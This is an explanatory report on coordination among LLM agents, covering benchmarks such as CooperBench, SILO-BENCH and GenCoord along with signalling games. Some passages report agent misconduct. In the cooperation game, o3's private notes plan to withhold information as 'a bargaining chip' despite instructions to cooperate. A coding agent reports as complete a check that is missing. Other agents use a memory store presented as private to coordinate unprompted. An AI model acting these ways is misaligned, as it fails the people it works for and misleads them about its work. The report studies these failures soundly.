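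An agent can also share too much, because a language model can lose track of what matters when irrelevant messages fill its context. In Pynadath and Tambe's model, reporting everything is optimal when messages are perfect and sending them carries no penalty, but agents in that model also lose nothing by reading them.

*CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter for this purpose. Its robots explore a house to answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether the television is on, and each robot has the others' questions as well as its own. When a robot sees an object, its language model classifies the object as a partner's target, something likely to be near that target, or something unrelated. A sofa is worth mentioning to a partner searching for the television, but a door probably isn't. The robot sends a message, giving the object's position, only if the model's confidence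 in a useful match passes a threshold.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to decide how confident a model must be. Zhang and colleagues took their examples from 20 household scenes, and they report that robots with the filter completed more tasks, and in less time, than the alternatives they tested. The method's name slightly overstates what it guarantees here. In its standard form, conformal prediction ensures that the set of accepted answers rarely omits the right one, but it does not limit how many irrelevant objects also get through. Where several objects might have been relevant, Zhang and colleagues treated the model's most confident option as correct, which could build the model's mistakes into the threshold.

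### Using words that the partner reads the same way

In one of the maze games, two Grok-3 agents each gave a sensible description of the maze, but the descriptions combined into a wrong one. Both agents numbered rows and columns from 1, starting at the top left. The first wrote coordinates as (row, column) and the second as (column, row), and neither stated which order it was using. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), read the same in either order, so the positions seemed to match when the agents compared them.

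The game turned on the two cells next to the start.

| Cell | In the maze | According to the first agent | According to the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the start | Open | (1,2) is open | (2,1) is hidden |
| Below the start | Wall | (2,1) is open | (1,2) is a wall |

The first agent suggested moving right to (1,2), which was open. The second replied that (1,2) was a wall, because it used those coordinates for the cell below the start. It proposed moving down to (2,1) instead, since the first agent had described (2,1) as open. The first agent noticed that its own map showed (1,2) as open, but it reasoned that a wall on either map must be a wall, so it agreed to move down into the cell that was actually a wall.

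The first agent had also misread its map, calling the cell below the start open when it was hidden. The agents could still have caught the problem. Both maps showed the same maze, so a contradiction meant either that someone had misread a map or that the two agents were talking about different cells. The first agent never considered the second possibility. It could have asked what its partner called the cell immediately to the right of the start, since any cell off the diagonal has a different name in each system.

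Ana and Ben's assistants could misunderstand each other in the same way about dates. An American assistant reads 4/5 as 5 April and a British one reads it as 4 May, but testing their understanding on 5/5 would not reveal the difference because both read it as 5 May. Message standards such as A2A are meant to prevent such mix-ups by fixing formats in advance, but they only help agents whose makers adopt them. Without a standard, an agent has to choose unambiguous wording. GPT-5 did this in one game by writing "r1c2" for row 1, column 2. Its partner understood, but the grading program did not recognise the notation and marked the game as a failure.

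The opening message matters so much because the partner tends to copy its style. When o3 and GPT-4.1 mini worked together, they did better or worse depending on which spoke first. When o3 opened, it sent its whole half of the map in coordinates, stated where the numbering began, and asked for the cells it could not see. GPT-4.1 mini typically opened by describing its surroundings and suggesting a move to the right. When o3 replied to such an opening, it still proposed coordinates, but it no longer tried to put the full map together and went along with planning one or two steps at a time.

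| Pair | Score when the stronger model opens | Score when the weaker model opens |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok-3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The last pair showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, and the differences for the last two pairs are within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with a copy of itself but 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini opened the conversation. That mixed pair also scored higher than two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two Sonnet 4 agents sometimes got stuck repeatedly confirming the last move, and a partner that kept proposing the next move may have broken the loop.

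The researchers used the effect of the opening in a method they call relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker, cheaper one replaces it after a few turns. The strong model was o3, and the weak one was either GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A single message from o3 was enough to improve both weak models substantially. The message could not have given away the route, because o3 saw only half of the map. It contained a way of naming cells and a request for the missing ones, after which the weaker model mostly had to follow instructions.

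Bringing in the strong model later helped less. When two weak agents talked first and o3 then replaced one of them, the benefit shrank as their exchange grew longer. By the time o3 joined, the agents had settled into a poor way of describing the maze, and o3 tended to adopt it. A firm with a limited budget for expensive models should therefore spend it on the first message. If the strong model helps mainly by settling the terms, a carefully written template might provide some of that benefit without one.

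### Checking that the message got through

Agreement between agents is weak evidence of understanding. In one game, two Gemini 2.5 Pro agents agreed to move down before either had checked its map for a wall. One then reread its map and found a wall there. Its partner reported that its own map showed the same wall, so either agent could have objected before they agreed.

Grok-3 mini was better at this. In a game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it proposed moving to a cell that Gemini now described as a wall, and pointed out that Gemini had earlier listed the same cell as open. Gemini rechecked its map, found that it had misread it, and agreed to the move. This fits what Clark and Brennan call grounding, because the agents didn't treat the cell as open until they had evidence that both read the map the same way.

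To find out how much grounding matters in general, the researchers had language models annotate conversations from 53 pairings, with 50 conversations from each. They gave every conversation a grounding score,

$$X = \frac{1}{8}\Big(R + \sum_{i=1}^{2}(g_i + s_i + m_i)\Big)$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ aligned with its partner on the start and goal, $s_i$ is 1 if it shared its map, and $m_i$ is 1 if it tried to merge the two maps. $R$ is 2 if the pair merged their maps at the beginning, 1 if they did so gradually and 0 if they never did. A pair scores 1 if both agents do everything at the beginning, and 0.875 if one of them leaves the merging to the other.

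Pairings with higher grounding scores also did better in the maze, with a correlation of 0.69. Agents that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, compared with 0.47 for agents that worked out their route as they went. But the benefit of planning depended on grounding. In a regression that controlled for model strength and route length, planning ahead added nothing when the grounding score was zero and about 0.24 when it was perfect. This makes sense because an agent can only guess at a long route through cells it has never seen or heard about.

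These are correlations, and some unmeasured quality of the better pairs could partly explain them. The relay experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the opening message and had the same weak models do the rest.

Disagreement is an ambiguous sign of how well agents understand each other. It occurred in about half of the annotated conversations, and the odds of it were 40% lower when both agents ran on the same model. Conversations started by a weak model also had fewer disputes about facts. The weak models were hardly better at reading maps, so they may just have objected less. A builder who treats the absence of arguments as a measure of understanding would overestimate such agents.

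### Combining the pieces

Even if every message arrives and makes sense, an agent still has to combine the contents. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 computing tasks and groups of 2 to 100 agents. Each agent received an equal share of the data, and all of them had to reach the correct answer. The agents decided what to send and to whom, using direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. On average, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B 8.2%. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Liu and colleagues left out closed models because of their cost.

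The success rates for DeepSeek-V3.1 show how quickly the task becomes harder as more agents need to hear from one another.

| Type of task | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect results in one place, such as finding the largest number | 85.0% | 68.7% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| Pass results along a chain, such as keeping a running total | 61.7% | 28.3% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
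| Exchange data among all agents, such as sorting a list | 36.2% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so larger groups also faced larger problems. Liu and colleagues controlled for this by giving a single agent all the data. On problems sized for ten agents, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent solved 60% of the all-to-all tasks, while a team of ten solved 9%. The size of the loss from splitting the data is uncertain, because the figures in this comparison don't match the averages reported for the same model elsewhere in the paper. For teams of two, the comparison implies a success rate of about 62%, but the overall results give 34%. If the lower figure is right, splitting the data reduced performance even more.

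The agents were good at working out who should talk to whom. To find the largest number, 20 agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 sent nearly all their messages to one agent, without being told to choose a collector. To compute running totals, they wrote mainly to their neighbours. But communication was sparser in larger groups. With 100 agents, each sent only about 14 messages on average, although there were 99 others. On the hardest tasks, having a self-appointed collector hurt performance because it received more data than it could process.

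Liu and colleagues classified the logs of about 300 runs, roughly half of them successful. In 37% of the runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. One agent contacted 28 of 100 agents and answered 208, but the right answer was 114. In 30%, the agents failed to agree on an answer. In one such run, 100 agents computing a checksum (a number that changes if any item of data changes) gave 12 different answers. In 29%, an agent received all the information it needed but miscalculated, in one case by 1. Many runs had more than one of these faults.

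The paper describes all these faults as a gap between communication and reasoning, but a builder needs to distinguish them because they need different fixes. An agent that stops too early needs a list of who has reported and a rule against answering until the list is complete. If an agent has all the numbers but adds them up wrongly, it should pass them to an ordinary program.

An agent cannot always wait for every other agent to report, so it may have to estimate the missing information. If 28 of 100 agents report an average of five meetings each, 500 is a reasonable guess for the total, provided that those 28 are typical. The same reports give only a lower limit for the largest number of meetings any agent has. They are useless for computing a checksum, which depends on every agent's data. Before it stops collecting reports, an agent therefore has to know whether partial data can answer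 its question.

### When an agent could help but does not

So far the failures have looked like lapses of attention or skill. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents always try to share. In their game, ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information that other agents may hold. A public directory lists who has each piece. Asking and sending are free, and the sender keeps its copy. An agent earns $10,000 in game money for each finished task it submits. Sending information earns nothing, but the instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total.

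The best policy is to ask for everything, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks. The models completed far fewer. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as the program, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many.

A low total could mean that agents didn't know how to play or that they withheld information. Yadav and colleagues separated these explanations by automating one side of the communication at a time. When the system made all the requests, the agents only had to respond and submit, so a remaining shortfall suggested that they had failed to share. When the system answered all requests truthfully, the agents only had to ask and submit, so a shortfall suggested that they lacked competence. The results, as a percentage of the program's total, were as follows.

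| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily when asked but was poor at asking for what it needed or submitting its work. o3 was good at asking and submitting but poor at sharing. It played almost perfectly when it did not need other copies of itself to reply, but terribly when it did. Consistent with this, about 39% of the private notes o3 wrote before acting contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, even though nothing in the game could be bought or sold. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".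 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

The evidence that o3-mini withholds information is weaker. It answered about 95% of the requests it received in normal play, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system made requests automatically. Unwillingness alone doesn't explain why this help would make a team worse. The system sent requests to every holder of every missing piece in every round, and the volume may have confused the agents. GPT-5 mini also did worse with automatic requests, though it had answered only 45% of requests in normal play.

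Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies: spelling out the best policy in the instructions, paying the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece, and hiding information such as the other agents' earnings. The following figures apply the reported gains and losses to each model's score in normal play.

| Model | Normal play | Explicit policy | Bonus for sending | Hidden earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
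| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's score, as expected if its agents had seen no reason to share. Yadav and colleagues suggest that explicit instructions help models that lack competence and that bonuses help models that lack willingness. GPT-5 mini is harder to explain this way because it seemed unwilling when the system made the requests, yet gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. Telling an agent to send whatever others ask for may teach it how to play, but it also removes any doubt about whether it should share. Hiding the earnings helped o3-mini most and made Claude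 Sonnet 4 worse, possibly because Sonnet 4 had used the public information to follow the group's progress.

Yadav and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its score, but they tested only eight models, all from 2025, and could easily have missed one. In Anthropic's newer hidden-profile results, more capable models did share and use information better, although agents in that task have no one to compete against.

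When information isn't private, a designer can have an ordinary program answer requests for it, so that sharing doesn't depend on an agent's willingness. This raised o3's performance from 17% to 95%, a larger gain than any instruction or bonus produced. Similarly, a calendar program could share Ana and Ben's free hours, leaving their assistants to decide only about the appointments themselves.

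## Dividing work and keeping commitments

Ana's and Ben's assistants each write in their own user's calendar, but agents that build something together often have to change the same thing, and one agent's change can ruin another's. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example. One agent renames a field in an interface that other parts of the program rely on, while a second agent writes new code that uses the old name. The changes can combine without warning and still leave a program that doesn't work.

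To avoid this, the agents have to agree on who does what and on what each may assume about the other's part, such as the name of that field. They also need to know when a change is final, so that nobody builds on a draft. Finally, they need a way to notice when an agent promises a change but never makes it.

### Two features in one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could settle these matters by talking. Each of its 652 tasks consists of a real open-source program and two features it lacks. Two agents add one feature each, working at the same time in separate copies of the program. Neither can see the other's assignment or code, but they can exchange messages at any time. At the end, the test system merges both sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

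The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the features could coexist. But in 77% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict, so two agents that ignore each other are likely to make conflicting changes.

For the solo baseline, one agent adds both features. The success rates below follow from the published counts of solved tasks.

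| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

A drop of somewhat more than 40% summarizes these results better than the two figures Khatua and colleagues give, which seem to disagree. Over all five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents did, or 41% fewer if every level of difficulty has equal weight. Khatua and colleagues put the paired success of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 25%, around 50% lower than the solo baseline, which is a rounded version of the top two rows. They also report an average drop of 30% across all models, which understates the counts. The abstract of the later conference version changes this to "at least 30%", which fits the counts.

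Khatua and colleagues also report that pairs of human developers who could not see each other's code solved nine out of ten tasks, while pairs of agents under the same constraints solved three out of ten. Neither the constraints nor weak programming fully explains the agents' failures. Pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone.

### Agreeing where to edit but not what to write

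Messages helped the agents avoid conflicting edits but did not otherwise help them produce working programs. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 agents produced a working program in 14% of tasks without messages and 20% with them. The researchers then repaired failed merges automatically, by keeping both agents' lines or by having a small language model resolve trivial conflicts. After these repairs, the success rate was 28% with or without messages. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, messages raised the success rate from 12% to 17% with an ordinary merge, but after repairs the rate was slightly lower with messages (26%) than without (27%).

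So the messages mostly prevented conflicts that software could have repaired anyway, and they took up as much as a fifth of an agent's actions. They would be more useful to a team without this repair step.

The instructions may be part of the reason. They covered preventing merge conflicts, naming exact line ranges and dividing each file into sections that don't overlap, but not agreeing on what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues found that better prompts helped only marginally, but their final prompt still focused on where to edit.

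In one failed task, two agents each had to add a setting to a function that sorts items into groups in Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. One agent's setting controlled whether the groups distinguish capital letters from small ones, and the other's reversed the order. The agents exchanged 10 messages totaling more than 3,000 words and agreed on which lines to edit and whose setting came first, but they never discussed whether the capital-letter setting should be on or off by default. It had to be off, and one sentence stating this would have prevented the failure.

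### From a warning to a broken merge

In another task, both agents had to add a text pattern to the same section of a file. The first agent's pattern recognised GUIDs, a kind of long identifier. The agent told its partner that the pattern included the curly braces around the identifier, and warned that their edits might overlap. It then warned more urgently that the changes would conflict if the partner also added the section heading and the GUID pattern. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the heading and both patterns. The merge kept the partner's GUID pattern, which had no curly braces, and the first agent's tests failed.

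Version-control software accepts two identical changes without a conflict, so the partner's plan to copy the whole section could have worked if the copy had been exact. But the partner could not see the original, and the first agent had described its pattern without making sure that the partner used the same text. Either agent could have prevented the failure: the first agent by pasting the exact line, or the partner by leaving that line alone.

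Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes this exchange and reports that Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, had expected the agents' fluent English to help them coordinate more closely but found that it often hid failures.

Khatua and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failed runs by what had visibly gone wrong. Human experts agreed with its classifications on 48 of 50 runs.

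| What went wrong | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Both agents built the same thing, and one version overwrote the other | 33.2% |
| The agents made incompatible design decisions | 29.7% |
| Messages repeated the same information | 14.7% |
| A direct question or request went unanswered | 8.7% |
| An agent made a claim that its partner could not check | 4.3% |
| An agent reported a change as complete, but it was missing | 3.7% |
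| Other problems, such as code that ran in the wrong order | 5.6% |

These are symptoms, and some, such as repetition, would not break a program by themselves. To find the causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. Only 26% failed because of poor communication, such as ignored questions.

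In one of the broken promises, an agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104. It later announced that the work was complete, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner had no access to the agent's copy, so it couldn't verify the claim. Khatua and colleagues suspect that this situation is especially awkward for language models, because their training teaches them to be wary of claims they can't verify.

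Successful pairs made more exact agreements. In one case, an agent offered two complete plans, each stating who would write what, and its partner only had to pick one. Khatua and colleagues also recommend making promises checkable, for example by pasting the first line of a new function into the conversation or by testing the merged program before declaring the work finished.

### Later results

Newer systems score much higher on CooperBench. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Relic* that their pairs solved 371 of 469 tasks (79.1%), which they describe as the best result for a system of peers. This score is not directly comparable with the original ones, because they excluded 183 tasks as broken. If nobody could have solved those tasks, the original success rates are too low for both single agents and pairs, though the relative drop from single agents to pairs would stay the same.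 But human pairs solved nine out of ten of the tasks they were given, which would be hard to explain unless few of those tasks were broken.

Du and colleagues compared pairs of agents with a single agent on 47 tasks, using the same model. The pairs solved 28 tasks and the single agent solved 26. The difference is too small to show that pairs are better, but it is far from the original drop of more than 40%.

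Relic lets agents turn repeated problems into enforced rules. If changes to an interface keep breaking other agents' code, an agent can propose a rule that someone else must review every such change. Once approved, the rule becomes part of the software that runs the agents. That software then assigns the reviewer and can reject a change that lacks the required evidence. In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues tested the rules on new agents with no memory of the earlier work. The agents' programs passed 25.4% of behavioural checks when the agents had no rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules and 41.2% when the software also enforced them.

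In the main experiment, teams of eight agents used an average of 4.3 million tokens per run without the rules and 7.3 million with them. The share of requirements that the teams met in full rose from 14.1% to 19.8% with the rules.

### Avoiding conflict by keeping apart

Each added agent creates more relationships to manage. In a small trial on 46 CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. *CoCoBench* (2026) found a smaller decline in simulated physical tasks, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, averaged over models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

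In Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal to merge its change into the main version. Anthropic tracked what share of pull requests the agents merged and how much they worked on each other's files.

For the second measure, let $p_{if}$ be the share of file $f$ that agent $i$ wrote. The agent's code sharing is the share that others wrote, averaged over its files and weighted towards those it wrote most of:

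$$s_i = \frac{\sum_f p_{if}\,(1-p_{if})}{\sum_f p_{if}}$$

An agent that works only on its own files scores 0. An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores $0.16/1.2$, or about 0.13. An agent that contributes a tenth of every file it touches scores 0.9.

The share of pull requests that were merged fell as groups of agents grew, most steeply for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and most stayed open. Their agents edited the same files, often made conflicting changes, and then abandoned those changes. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but their agents rarely edited each other's files.

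Agents can avoid merge conflicts by each editing only their own files, which takes little discussion once everyone knows who owns what. But an agent can still rename something that another agent's file depends on, and agents are less likely to notice faults in each other's work. A group of agents can therefore have a high merge rate without cooperating well.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents merged most of their changes while also working on shared files. Its code sharing was high only compared with the other models, and its games were no better than theirs. The merging and sharing measures show whether agents can combine their work, but not how good the result is.

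Another problem is that copies of one model with the same instructions tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 gave their separate line of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Such agents need something to tell them apart, such as a list where each agent claims a task before starting it.

### Locks and claims

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, described using such a list in a January 2026 engineering report. Its agents coordinated through a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing, making the others wait until it finished.

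With 20 agents, the group did only as much work as two or three agents would have done without the waiting. Toby Ord's exponent $\lambda$ would be about 0.23 to 0.37 here, well below the 0.5 to 0.7 he estimated for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Some agents also failed while holding a lock, some tried to take a lock they already held, and others changed the file without locking it.

Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, in which agents read freely but a write fails if the data has changed since the agent last read it. This removes most of the waiting, but an agent whose write fails has to use more tokens to try again. Cursor found it simpler and more robust than locks. But the agents chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems, which Cursor attributed to the lack of a hierarchy. The rule itself may have contributed, because the longer an agent works on a change, the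 more likely it is that another agent will alter the data first and cause the write to fail.

Cursor eventually stopped giving its agents equal status. The programmer Simon Willison describes the later design, in which planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete. Hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines of code this way and used trillions of tokens, or on the order of a million per line.

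A team can also prevent overlap before the work begins. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* treats this as a scheduling problem. Each task comes with a list of the parts of the program it will change, and a planner lets tasks run at the same time only if those parts don't overlap. The planner also orders the merges so that a change to an interface is merged before the code that uses it. The renamed field would then do no harm, as long as the second agent adapts to the new name. The method adds a planning step and some waiting, and it depends on knowing in advance what each task will change.

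Coding agents often discover halfway through a task that they need to edit another file. *Claim Plane* (2026) lets agents change their enforceable claims as they work, and checks whether each new claim is compatible with the others. The design has little evidence behind it so far. When the paper appeared in July 2026, a planned test on 30 pairs of CooperBench features had not yet been run.

### Coordinating through the work itself

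Agents can sometimes coordinate without claims or messages, by reacting to what others have already done. Biologists call this stigmergy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual example, in which an ant returning from food leaves a scent trail that later ants follow and strengthen. For LLM agents, the trail might be a shared document, a code repository or a queue of tasks.

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether agents would coordinate without knowing that other agents were present. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a place to store notes. The instructions presented this store as private, but all four agents shared it, and two of them held complementary halves of one calculation. Some agents completed the joint calculation by using the shared notes, their only source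 for the missing half, without being prompted to. A shared cache or memory can therefore connect agents that a developer meant to keep apart. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating such stores, labelling entries by agent and logging their use.

Stigmergy needs no tokens for messages, but agents use tokens to reread the shared work, and they learn of a change only when they next look. Two agents may also edit the same passage before either sees the other's change. *CodeCRDT* (2025) builds on conflict-free replicated data types, which some shared text editors also use. These merge edits so that every copy ends up the same, whatever order the edits arrive in. But identical copies can still contain a broken program. Even with a synchronised file, the two Jinja agents could have chosen the wrong default.

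### Committing before acting

*CoAct*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lets agents freely use tools that change nothing, such as web search, and has them write useful findings to a shared memory in short messages. Agents must jointly choose any action that changes something shared or visible to outsiders, such as booking a flight. The rules differ because repeating a search wastes some tokens, while booking the same flight twice wastes money.

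CoAct did better than a single agent, agents that did not communicate, and agents in unstructured discussion on tasks in mathematics, web research, financial analysis and user assistance. It also used communication tokens more efficiently than unstructured discussion did. Its main delay comes from joint choices, which have to wait for the slowest agent to respond, so it suits jobs with few irreversible steps. Adding more agents or using a stronger model did not always improve the results.

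*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the promise itself more precise. Suppose two agents in Minecraft have an order for a crafting table. The first agent sees the order, but only the second knows which of them must craft it. If the second agent must craft it, the first should hand over planks. Otherwise, the first should make the table and hand it over.

Instead of discussing this, an agent sends a short coded plan that lists its own steps and the steps it wants its partner to take. If the partner's information calls for a different division, the reply proposes one, and the first agent revises its plan. Once the two parts fit together, they form a commitment. The sender owes the delivery, and the receiver owes its own steps only after the delivery has arrived. The system considers the commitment fulfilled if

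$$F = H \wedge T$$

where $H$ means that the receiver verifiably got the item and $T$ means that the agreed final result exists. The system checks both in the game, so it does not rely on either agent's word. It records the delivery as an event, because the planks disappear once the receiver has made them into a table.

Zhu and colleagues compared three message formats, using a small model (0.8 billion parameters) on a local computer. Agents completed all 128 test tasks with each format, but some formats used more resources than others.

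| Message format | Output tokens | Bytes sent to partner | Median time to commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short coded plan | 79 | 76 | 2.3 seconds |
| Same content in JSON, a common data format | 268 | 303 | 7.1 seconds |
| Ordinary language | 266 | 1,061 | 7.1 seconds |

JSON took as long as ordinary language because the model had to write about as many tokens, so a structured message does not necessarily save time. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a larger model that the agents used over the internet, the coded plan needed 100 tokens and an average of 4.3 seconds, compared with 276 tokens and 6.2 seconds for dialogue.

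Agents that committed to several steps at once also made about a third fewer decisions than agents that committed to one step at a time. They succeeded in 98.1% of tasks of a kind they had not trained on, compared with 91.3% for the one-step agents. But nothing in these Minecraft worlds changed unexpectedly, and messages always arrived. In a less predictable setting, agents might have to abandon a long plan halfway through. Zhu and colleagues also tested only pairs of agents with a shared set of skills, and the tasks were much narrower than writing software together.

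GenCoord checks separately whether the agents kept their commitment and whether they completed the original task. In one test, Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave the first agent the wrong information about who should do the crafting. The agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled all of them, but completed none of the tasks as assigned. In another test, the agents had to choose the assignment from a written description. They failed 2,198 times after forming a commitment, 2,181 of those times because they correctly carried out the wrong assignment.

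## Coordinating with an unfamiliar agent

GenCoord's agents could send plans back and forth until the two parts fitted together. Agents from different makers sometimes have to act without such an exchange, or with only a crude signal. Suppose Ana's assistant needs to tell Ben's assistant whose office to meet at, but the calendar program only lets it attach a coloured flag to the meeting. Green could mean Ana's office and red Ben's, or the other way round. Both codes work equally well, and the assistants can't agree on one beforehand.

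Hayler and colleagues tested LLM agents on nine small games, most of which pose some version of this problem. The agents knew the full rules and knew that their partners would be produced independently. They were instructed to aim for a high score with such partners.

### One light and two animals

The game Hayler and colleagues studied most closely is Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, each equally likely. Bob is behind a wall and has to guess which. Alice moves first, then Bob, and they share the points.

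| Player | Choice | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | End the game | 1 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice | Turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | 0.5 |
| Bob | Guess correctly | 10 |
| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |

If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, so the pair is sure of $-5 + 10 = 5$ points. If she uses the light instead, and Bob guesses and reads it correctly with probability $p$, the pair can expect

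$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

This is more than 5 only if $p$ is greater than 0.75. Strangers have no reason to prefer one code to the other, so for them $p$ is 0.5 and the expected value of using the light is 0, which is less than they would get by ending the game at once.

Bob needs much less confidence than Alice. Once the light is on, guessing beats declining when $20p - 10 > 0.5$, or $p > 0.525$. Bob will therefore guess even if he leans only slightly towards one reading, so Alice cannot count on him to avoid the risk she has created.

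### What the models did

Most of the models used the light. When Hayler and colleagues paired different models, the scores were well below the 5 points guaranteed by removing the wall. Gemini 3 Pro always turned the light on for a cat, so two copies of it interpreted the signal correctly, but other models often did not. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to turn the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so it gave Bob no information. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points and scored zero or less in 53% of games, while two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 points.

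Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the safe strategy nearly every time. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they declined to guess when they saw only the light.

Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that played both roles. Programs averaged 9.75 points when playing with themselves, because the same code played both Alice and Bob. When programs by different models played together, the average fell to −0.51. Even programs written by the same model on separate occasions could be incompatible. Those by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5 with each other, though that figure comes from only three pairs.

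### Why an arbitrary code seemed natural

In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that it had no inherent reason to prefer either code, but reasoned that an action such as turning on a light usually stands for the first option listed, which was the cat. GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as an active warning, concluded that the "natural convention" was dog, and never considered declining to guess.

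Hayler and colleagues attribute this to a strong aversion to the 5-point penalty for removing the wall. The penalty is certain and appears in the rules, while an agent notices the risk of a misread signal only if it considers how its partner will interpret the light. The models may have reasoned badly about their partners or failed to notice that no convention existed, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two.

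Models played worse when Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was a copy, although a model with a settled idea of the natural code should do well in that case. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on for either animal. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, they removed the wall in about half of the games, down from over 95%. The models behaved as if they shared a code with their copies, but they didn't use one consistently.

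Changing the wording also changed how the models played, although the payoffs stayed the same. When Alice chose between a red and a blue light instead of on and off, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B ended the game early more often as Alice, and still more often when the rules were in German.

Translation can also cause agents to misread each other even when they follow the same rule. Many of the programs matched options by their order, pairing cat with on and dog with off. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs cat with off. Agreeing to use alphabetical order would settle this, but only among agents that read the rules in the same language. In German, dog (*Hund*) comes before cat (*Katze*), so an agent with German rules and one with English rules could still misread each other. The same could happen to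 agents that use different language versions of a website.

### More reasoning helps some models and not others

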